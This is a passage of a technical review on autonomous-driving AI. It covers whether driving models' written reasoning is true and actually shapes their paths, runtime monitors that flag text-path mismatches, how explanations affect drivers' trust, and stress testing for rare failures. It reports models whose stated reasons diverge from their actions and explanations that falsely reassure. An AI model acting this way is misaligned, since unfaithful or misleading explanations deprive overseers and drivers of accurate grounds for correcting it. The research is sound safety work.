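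For example, one network might plan a merge from the camera images while another writes, from the same images, that there are cones ahead. The sentence is true and the path matches it, but the sentence did not influence the path. If another model mistakes shadows for cones, writes the same sentence and merges because of it, the sentence influences the path even though it is false.

Influence comes closest to faithfulness, but a sentence can influence the path and still leave out a more important cause.

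### Is the text true of the scene?

Yu and colleagues ran the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses scenes reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of text and path. Annotators judged each text without looking at the path. They counted a text as reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the reason fitted the manoeuvre.

Fifty of the texts, a third of the total, failed, and 43 of those made claims that the scene did not support. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead and included an instruction to keep a distance from it. Texts about staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. This is unfortunate because people need an explanation more when a car changes lanes than when it stays in its lane.

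Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the one-third error rate may not hold in ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the pairs, although a second person agreed on 9 of the 10 reliability labels they both assigned.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers took objects that a model had named as the reason for its action, erased them from the camera images and ran the model again. In its new text, the model never treated the missing object as present, so the text does depend on the images. But the test could only use objects that the researchers could find in the images and erase, so it left out anything the model had invented. Its result is therefore compatible with the many unsupported claims that Yu and colleagues found.

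A true statement about the scene may still cite something irrelevant. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The car can proceed because the light is green. The pedestrian does not affect the moving car yet but would after stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences and tested 13 models on them.

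Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6 percent, where guessing would give 45.8 percent. Alpamayo 1.5, which Chembu and colleagues compare with it as a driving model built on the same backbone, scored 36.9 percent. They attribute such losses to rewards that tie a model's reasoning to its path. The answer format may also have contributed to the below-chance score, because answers that the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong.

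Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's score on the questions and the error in its paths. The correlation was −0.1, where −1 would mean that better answers always went with smaller errors. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths and came seventh on the questions. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The comparison also cannot show whether the text influences the path inside any one model, because a model could follow its own text closely and still be bad at answering questions.

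### Does the path carry out the text?

Yu and colleagues checked consistency only for the 100 reliable texts, because ignoring a bad instruction may produce a better path. In 26 of these, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. For example, a path counted as inconsistent if it only slowed down when the text said to stop.

Manalu and colleagues report a much worse result for the same model. They selected scenes in which the text specified going left or right and checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46 percent) and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49 percent), both close to the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA, another group's driving model, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93 percent).

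This measure can mislead on bends, because Manalu and colleagues used the raw sideways position of the path's last point, which on a bend depends mostly on the road. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo's text is "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The car does move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane bends right, so the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading and appears to contradict the text.

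A bend that shifts the path sideways by several metres can easily hide a nudge of 1.5 metres. If left and right bends were about equally common, they would push the agreement towards 50 percent, even for a model that carried out every nudge. A model that ignored its text would also score about 50 percent, so the two can't be distinguished by this count. Measuring the same 155 paths from the centre of the lane would show the difference.

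AutoVLA's high score is not a fair comparison either. Its paths for "left" and "right" ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns or lane changes that are easy to distinguish from following a bend in the road. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction along with the images. If the instruction gives the direction, the text and path can agree because both follow it. The choice of recordings does not explain the gap by itself, because AutoVLA's path still matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes from the recordings used for Alpamayo.

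### Using a mismatch as an alarm

A mismatch between text and path may be a useful warning even if the text doesn't influence the path, because contradictory outputs from the same model suggest that something is wrong. Yu and colleagues built several runtime monitors to look for such mismatches.

The simplest translates text and path into fixed action labels and compares them. Another gives the text and the raw positions to a separate AI model, which judges whether they match. The lane-aware monitor also gives this judge the car's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map. These are some of the results on the 100 reliable texts:

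| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching pairs wrongly flagged (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Raw positions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Lane-aware, with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware, with Jev 1.14 as judge | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

F1 combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The best monitor caught 21 of 26 mismatches, and 21 of its 25 alarms were correct. Across four judges, F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 on raw positions and from 0.65 to 0.82 with lane information. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms on bends.

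Yu and colleagues based their fixed-label monitor, which performed poorly, on the published description of the consistency reward NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo. If the original reward works no better, training often rewarded paths that did not match the written reasoning and penalised paths that did. The reconstruction may differ from NVIDIA's software, though.

Annotators rated 7 of the 26 mismatched paths as unsafe (27 percent), compared with 2 of the 74 matching paths (3 percent). The difference is large, but it rests on only nine unsafe paths. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches with every judge. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths, depending on the judge, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily. The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect consistency check would miss them.

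Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but the lane-aware monitor typically took 3.75 seconds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the judges. At 50 km/h a car covers 52 metres in that time. Jev 1.14 took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms. In a test with a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 percent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent. Before all of these tests, people had also removed the unreliable texts, which nobody could do in a moving car.

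### Changing the text to see whether the path moves

Neither truth nor consistency shows that the text influences the path. To test influence, Manalu and colleagues left the camera images alone and changed the text. They let each model write its own text, replaced it with an edited version and had the model produce a path from that. They then measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. They made five kinds of edit:

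- Deletion removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with a meaningless string of dots of the same length.
- A rewrite by a language model changes the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- Negation uses a fixed template to deny the decision, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the way is clear.
- A swap inserts the decision from another scene.

A path may shift a little after any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the shift that this caused:

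effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

For comparison, they blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average shifts in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of recordings they used. ORION is another driving model that writes text.

| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Rewrite | Negation | Swap | Blank cameras |
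|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning moved its path by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is 19 percent of the 3.28 metres by which blanking the cameras moved the path. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect of any change in meaning, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

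Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which is less surprising because ORION's planner works from an internal signal instead of reading the text. AutoVLA's result is more informative because its path nearly always matched its text, yet giving it a decision from another scene hardly changed the path. Aலose match between text and path is therefore weak evidence that the text influences the path.

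In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, while all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The model seems able to drive from the images alone, but a wrong sentence can still pull it off course. Testing only deletion would therefore wrongly suggest that the text was irrelevant.

The 19 percent figure does not mean that the text determines a fifth of the decision. Suppose the original path moves the car 0.75 metres to the left and the edited text specifies 0.75 metres to the right. Following the new text exactly would shift the path by 1.5 metres, which is still less than half of 3.28. Changing "stop" to "drive on" could shift it much further. It would be fairer to compare the actual shift with the shift expected if the model fully followed the new text. The average may also combine scenes in which the model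 followed the text completely with others in which it did not respond at all.

The experiment with erased objects supports the same conclusion. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had given a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. After the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because of a different vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

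### Why other tests find a stronger link

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also intervened on the text of driving models but seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call the link between text and driving in Alpamayo 1.5 "strongly causal", but in ORION, whose text agreed best with its driving, the text did not influence the driving.

The two studies agree about much of this. Both find that the text has more influence in Alpamayo 1.5 than in ORION, and that a model can score high on agreement without its text having much influence. Part of their dispute is about what counts as a strong effect. An effect clearly larger than that of a paraphrase is causal, even if it is small compared with the effect of blanking every camera.

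In Nguyen and colleagues' study, what stood out in the images also limited how far the text could influence the path. A false sentence might, for example, make the car slow down on an empty road but fail to make it accelerate towards a lorry. The average influence a study measured would then depend on how many scenes of each kind it included. Yu and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues worked in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets, whereas Manalu and colleagues used real recordings.

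In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with contradictory instructions, and the model's path did not change, whichever inputs they masked. This result is hard to reconcile with the description "strongly causal". But it covers only one scene, and Manalu and colleagues' average could include scenes in which the text has no effect.

According to Yu and colleagues, when Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1, the path shifted 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it stayed the same. This is limited evidence that the text influences the path, because the disturbance can change both separately. If fog hides a pedestrian, the model may stop mentioning the pedestrian and also stop braking, even if the action expert never uses the text. One could test this by keeping the foggy images and restoring the original text. If the car then brakes,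 the text influenced the driving.

The public version of Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning, according to Manalu and colleagues, although the paper that introduced the model describes such training. Testing that version therefore doesn't test the consistency reward. Alpamayo 1.5 did receive reinforcement learning and otherwise shares the design. The effect of negating the decision was 0.101 metres in the public Alpamayo-R1 and 0.600 metres in Alpamayo 1.5, and the effect of swapping it was 0.070 and 0.475 metres. This is the best sign so far that training can give the text more influence on the driving. The left-or-right count did not improve, but bends in the road may have hidden any change.

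### Training a model to mean what it writes

Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained a driving model of their own with a learned critic called Pinocchio. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it produces a path. Pinocchio checks five links:

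- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path fits the justification

The last check catches cases where a vague decision such as "keep lane" fits the path but the stated reason does not. The critic estimates the probability that each link holds, and the driving model earns more reward when these probabilities are higher. It also earns a reward for accurate paths.

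On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, all five links held in 61.4 percent of cases, compared with 43.4 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 percent for one whose text an AI judge had compared with a reference explanation. The path error was slightly larger than that of the model rewarded only for paths, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels that trained the critic and judged these results, so part of the gain may come from fitting Gemini's judgements. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of examples, depending on the link.

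Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all five checks does not prove faithfulness. A model could write a coherent account and still compute its path some other way.

They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes, to test whether the models would respond in both text and path. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The model trained with Pinocchio gave a matching response in text and path in 7.6 percent of scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6 percent. The 1.6-fold improvement that Foutter and colleagues report is therefore based on about five scenes against three.

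The model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 percent of scenes, and its text responded in 18.2 percent. If these responses were independent, both would be expected in about four scenes.

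## When explanations lead people to trust the car correctly

Telling a driver that cones block the right lane improves safety only if it helps the driver make a better decision about whether to let the car carry on. An explanation can fail to do this even if it is true and shaped the car's path. Many studies of explanations instead measure whether people trust the car more afterwards, which is easier to measure.

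### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A widely used definition from Lee and See (2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as keeping your foot off the brake while the car merges. Trustworthiness is a property of the car, roughly how well it drives in a given situation. A nervous robotaxi passenger relies on the car without trusting it, because they can't take the wheel.

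Lee and See name three bases of trust, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) summarises as competence, understanding and intent. People can see how competently a car drives, but they usually need an explanation to understand how it decides.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), which argues against simply trying to raise trust. In a car, calibrated trust shows up as reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the car is in the situation at hand. At the coned lane there are four possible outcomes:

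| | Person relies on the car | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Car is right (it merges) | Correct reliance | Undertrust: a needless intervention |
| Car is wrong (it heads for the cones) | Overtrust: nobody corrects the error | Correct intervention |

One missed error doesn't prove overtrust, because the driver may have been looking elsewhere or had too little time. A pattern of behaviour is better evidence. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta. Some knowingly broke the rules for using the system, while others used it in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or its limits were unclear. Explaining the limits better might help people who don't know them, but probably not those who ignore them on purpose.

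A driver's total number of correct decisions can rise even when safety falls. Suppose a car makes 1,000 manoeuvres and gets 10 wrong. Without explanations, the driver corrects 8 of the 10 errors and intervenes needlessly 50 times. With explanations, the driver corrects 5 errors and intervenes needlessly 10 times. Correct decisions rise from 948 to 985, but uncorrected errors also rise, from 2 to 5.

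### Four things that have to go right

The argument that explanations make driving safer has four premises:

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person understands it in time.
4. The person then acts better than they would have without it.

Explanations are often unfaithful, as a third of Alpamayo 1.5's texts were in Yu and colleagues' test. Even a faithful explanation may describe the road as open if the car failed to detect traffic cones.

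A supervising driver should be watching the road, but has to look away to read an explanation on a screen. Spoken explanations avoid this problem but can interrupt the driver.

At 100 km/h, a three-second sentence also takes up more than half of the time before the car reaches the cones. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend naming only the most important cause, because explanations given during or just before an action are especially demanding. But that cause can be hard to identify, as with the planner that would have slowed down for either the cones or the sign.

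The last premise is the least certain, and the Concept-Wrapper Network's online studies did not test it. A driver may respond to an explanation by relaxing.

Even if each step succeeded in 80 percent of the cases that reached it, all four would succeed in only 41 percent.

### Messages about how and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself when a collision was imminent. Just before it braked, one group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

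Students accepted the car more when they heard why it was braking. Those who heard both "Car is braking" and the reason drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still the driver's job. But the combined message also made drivers more anxious, and the researchers conclude that the message drivers like best may not be the safest.

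The evidence for a safety benefit is weak. Of six measures of safe driving, the messages significantly affected only road-edge excursions, and "Obstacle ahead" on its own did not reduce them. The car braked only for real hazards, so it made no mistakes for the students to correct. The experiment shows that a message can affect how people steer, but it does not test whether they rely on the car at the right times.

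University of Michigan Robotics' *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* describes an experiment in which the car explained its plan before acting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reports that earlier driving studies had also found that explanations do not always increase trust or make people prefer the car.

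An explanation given after the car acts is too late to help the driver prevent that mistake, though it may help with the next one. An earlier explanation can become outdated if the car changes its plan before acting.

### Showing what the car sees

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations on passengers in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to the view. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental load, even though it did not explain why the car acted as it did. For passengers who feel overwhelmed, Kim and colleagues suggest showing explanations only in risky situations.

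In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), a person secretly played the part of the automation. This is a sensible precaution on public roads, but it means the study could not show whether the display helped people notice a real system's errors.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The car failed silently six times for each driver, for example by missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the car missed a pedestrian, the box could be missing or the green line could run straight through the person, so an attentive driver could spot the failure by comparing the display with the road.

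The boxes improved drivers' self-reported awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale where the average was 5.2. The green line raised trust by 15.5 points and the combination by 20.8, on a scale where the average was 45.7. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, which they did in about 85 percent of events. Drivers who were more aware of the situation took over more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. With only 12 drivers per display, the study had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

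The higher trust is hard to interpret, because the drivers rated a car that kept failing. Perhaps they felt confident because the display helped them anticipate the failures, which would be reasonable. Or they may have liked the green line and trusted the car too much. Wang and colleagues' trust score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Displays of uncertainty raise the same problem. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one, a simple symbol with human features raised both trust and awareness. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars lowered trust, but people took control sooner. The bars may have been better for safety if they indicated uncertainty at the right moments, because people should trust a car less when it is likely to make a mistake.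 Such displays don't help when the car makes a mistake but its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Choosing when to speak

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied interruptions with 41 passengers in a virtual, fully automated car. The passengers watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video on the phone. A voice either commented on every event immediately, or spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

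Passengers found the selective policy more appropriate and much less disruptive, but they did not trust the car more. Hamid and colleagues had chosen the response to each event in advance, whereas a real car would have to detect whether its passenger was busy. Their results also apply only to passengers who have nothing to correct. If a driver were approaching a closed lane at 100 km/h, the car would travel more than 500 metres during a 20-second delay.

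### When the explanation is false

People can judge a car more harshly for a false explanation even when it drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated driving clips. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions with identical driving. In the first version, the explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, only the reason was wrong, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, the stated action was wrong too, such as merging when the car was braking.

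| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The car drove correctly and lawfully in every clip that Kaufman and colleagues analysed, so every choice to take control counts as undertrust in the table of four outcomes. Those choices were still understandable. When a car calls a pedestrian a cyclist, viewers can't tell whether only the explanation is wrong or the car has misjudged the scene, so they may reasonably worry about its next decision.

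A company can avoid this reaction by fixing the car's perception or by making the explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides in virtual reality. On one ride, the car used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any perception errors. On the other two, it used specific words, and errors showed up in 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

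Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 2.81 with the vague explanations, 2.79 with one error and 3.93 with twelve. The vague explanations left passengers about as calm as accurate perception did, and they would sound the same however many errors the car made. Some designers aim for calm. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, want their system to give a "clear and reassuring explanation" when it cannot carry out a passenger's request. Reassurance is a reasonable aim for a passenger who has no controls, as long as the explanation is also true, but a supervising driver sometimes needs to be alarmed.

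A false explanation that is specific and persuasive is even more dangerous. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this outside driving, with more than 200 people who received AI advice on questions in fields such as medicine and business. When wrong advice came with a persuasive explanation, people trusted it almost as much as correct advice. The most misleading explanations resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence. People were more easily misled on harder tasks.

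Kaufman and colleagues' viewers probably reacted differently because they could see the pedestrian and knew that the explanation was wrong. Drivers can't always check the explanation themselves. Suppose a car approaches the closed lane at night and displays "Cones mark roadworks on the hard shoulder. This lane is open." A driver who would have braked at the first sight of cones has a reason to wait, and may not see that the cones cross the lane until it is too late. This driver would have been safer with no explanation. A line showing the car's path straight through the cones would be more useful, because the driver could compare it with the road.

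The experiments with drivers and passengers do not show how people respond when a car makes a mistake and its explanation hides it. The cars in Koo's, Kaufman's and Omeiza's studies drove correctly, and Wang and colleagues' display exposed the car's mistakes. A proper test would combine a driving error with a false reassurance and give the person a working brake pedal.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) show how to score such a test in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They counted how often people followed the AI when it was right and how often they followed it when it was wrong. People were better at telling when to follow the AI if they saw either its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases.

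A carmaker could likewise tell drivers before a trip how often the system misses lane closures at night, so that they wouldn't have to take in an explanation under time pressure on the road. But Behzad and colleagues' participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a driver who needlessly overrides the car may never find out that it would have merged safely.

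## What robustness means and how stress tests find failures

A carmaker has to measure how often its system misses lane closures at night before it can tell drivers the rate. Ordinary test drives turn up few examples, because closures are a small part of night driving and the system misses only a small share of them.

### Robustness and average performance

A driving system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when conditions differ from those in its training, whether the differences are accidental or deliberate. Average performance can hide a lack of robustness because common conditions dominate the average. Suppose planner A fails in 0.1 percent of ordinary scenes and 20 percent of scenes with closed lanes, while planner B fails in 0.3 percent of both. The table shows each planner's failures in 10,000 scenes.

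| | 50 closed lanes | 500 closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 20 | 110 |
| Planner B | 30 | 30 |

Planner A looks better than the other planner until a summer of roadworks reverses their ranking, although neither has changed. A good average can hide a weakness in the same way. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), yet cars from that fleet kept driving into closed freeway lanes.

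A claim of robustness needs to specify the change in conditions and what performance counts as acceptable. A planner may handle rain well but fail around traffic cones. If a test counts only collisions, a car can pass even if it stops unnecessarily for every shadow.

### Four threats

The first threat is sensor degradation, where the street is ordinary but dirt, low sun or heavy rain spoils the readings. Engineers can imitate this by blurring recorded images. Adding a second type of sensor helps if the same weather doesn't spoil its readings too.

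In an unfamiliar situation, the sensors work but the training data contained little like the scene. Flooded roads may be an example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road but only slow down instead of stopping. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. That shrinks the operational design domain but doesn't make the planner better at handling floods.

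Rare combinations consist of familiar things that seldom occur together. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Officers directing traffic and blocked views are both common enough to test separately, but a car could pass both tests and still fail when the two coincide.

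Deliberate manipulation means that someone alters what a car's sensors detect, perhaps in a way that a person would not notice. The frequency of such a change in normal traffic is then a poor guide to the risk, because a pattern that would appear by accident once in a billion kilometres can appear every day if somebody puts it there. It is more useful to measure how large a change the system can tolerate.

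### Why miles are slow evidence

The obvious way to measure safety is to drive a lot and count the crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to support a claim about its failure rate:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The number of miles that cars must drive without a failure to demonstrate their reliability depends on the desired confidence and the probability of driving one mile without a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

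That is the best case. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for those hundred cars.

Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's 4,488 cars could cover 275 million miles in about 102 days at that pace. But they would be driving among the public, whom the evidence is supposed to protect. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until large numbers of automated vehicles were on the roads.

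The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo changes its software often, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count unless engineers can show that the earlier miles are still relevant to the new version.

Counting milder events is faster. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without one. But a car that causes few minor injuries doesn't necessarily cause few deaths, because the two may happen for different reasons. For example, how often a car has low-speed bumps is weak evidence of whether it will drive into a work zone at full speed.

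### Scenario catalogues

Engineers look for failures mostly in simulation. In the simplest kind of stress test, an engineer describes a situation, such as a lane closure, and lists what can vary, such as the spacing of the cones, the car's speed and the gap in the next lane. Software then runs the driving system on many combinations of values for these variables.

Scenario catalogues appeal to regulators because they are easy to repeat and explain. But the number of possible scenarios grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, so engineers must leave most of them out. The share of scenarios a car fails also doesn't measure how often it would fail on the road, because a catalogue may give common and very rare layouts equal weight.

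Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than stress testing because it can prove that a failure is impossible in a mathematical model of the system. However, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such proofs are hard to produce for large, complex systems and often rely on simplified models. Searching for failures works on much larger systems but generally cannot prove that none remain.

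### Searching for the likeliest failure

In almost any simulation, a search can make the car crash. An oncoming driver only has to swerve at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the likeliest way for a failure to happen. Their method, adaptive stress testing, trains a learning agent to control the conditions around the car. It works as follows:

1. Engineers define the failure, such as entering a coned-off lane, and estimate how probable each disturbance is. A disturbance can be sensor noise, a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre.
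2. At each moment of a simulated drive, the agent chooses the disturbances, and the driving software responds as it normally would.
3. The agent earns more reward if the drive ends in a failure and if the disturbances it chose were probable ones.
4. Over many drives, the agent shifts towards choices that earned a high reward.

If the disturbances at different moments are independent, the probability of the whole path is the product of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which can serve as a reward at every step:

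log p(path) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₜ)

Suppose a car enters the closed lane if its cameras miss the cones four times in a row, with a probability of 0.1 each time. This path has a probability of 0.0001 and a score of −9.2. The car also enters the lane if a lorry forces it aside, which has a probability of one in a million and a score of −13.8. The agent would learn to choose the missed cones, and engineers would probably want to fix that failure first.

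The result depends heavily on the probabilities in the first step. If glare hides the cones once, it will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. With a 90 percent chance of each further miss, the path's probability is 0.073, more than 700 times as high. The simulation has to represent the glare itself to estimate this probability correctly.

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, identified more probable failures than the earlier tree search and did so more efficiently.

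Later work addressed weaknesses in adaptive stress testing. Running a new search for every starting position takes a lot of computation, so *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a solver that exploits similarities between starting positions. An agent rewarded for probable disturbances may learn to choose only harmless ones and never reach a failure. Engineers often prevent this by giving the agent hints, such as a reward for bringing a pedestrian closer to the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) found failures at a pedestrian crossing without such hints by using an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance.

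Finding a failure isn't always useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor measure of how often the car fails overall. A thousand other paths to failure, each a hundredth as likely, would together be ten times as likely as that one.

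### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Importance sampling estimates the overall rate. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, and the calculation corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the real probability of a set of conditions x and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is the mean, over N simulated drives, of

I(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the test makes heavy glare 50 times as common as it really is, each failure in heavy glare counts for only a fiftieth. On average, the correction exactly cancels the exaggeration, provided that q gives some chance to every condition in which the car could really fail.

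If a car fails in one drive in a million, plain simulation needs about 100 million drives to estimate that failure rate with a relative error of 10 percent. The relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so this takes about 100 failures.

Now suppose the test conditions make the car fail in 1 percent of drives, and every failure has about the same weight. That weight must be about 0.0001, because 0.01 × 0.0001 is one in a million. After 10,000 drives there are again about 100 failures, and the estimate is

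(100 × 0.0001) / 10,000 = 0.000001

with the same error of about 10 percent. The test has become 10,000 times faster.

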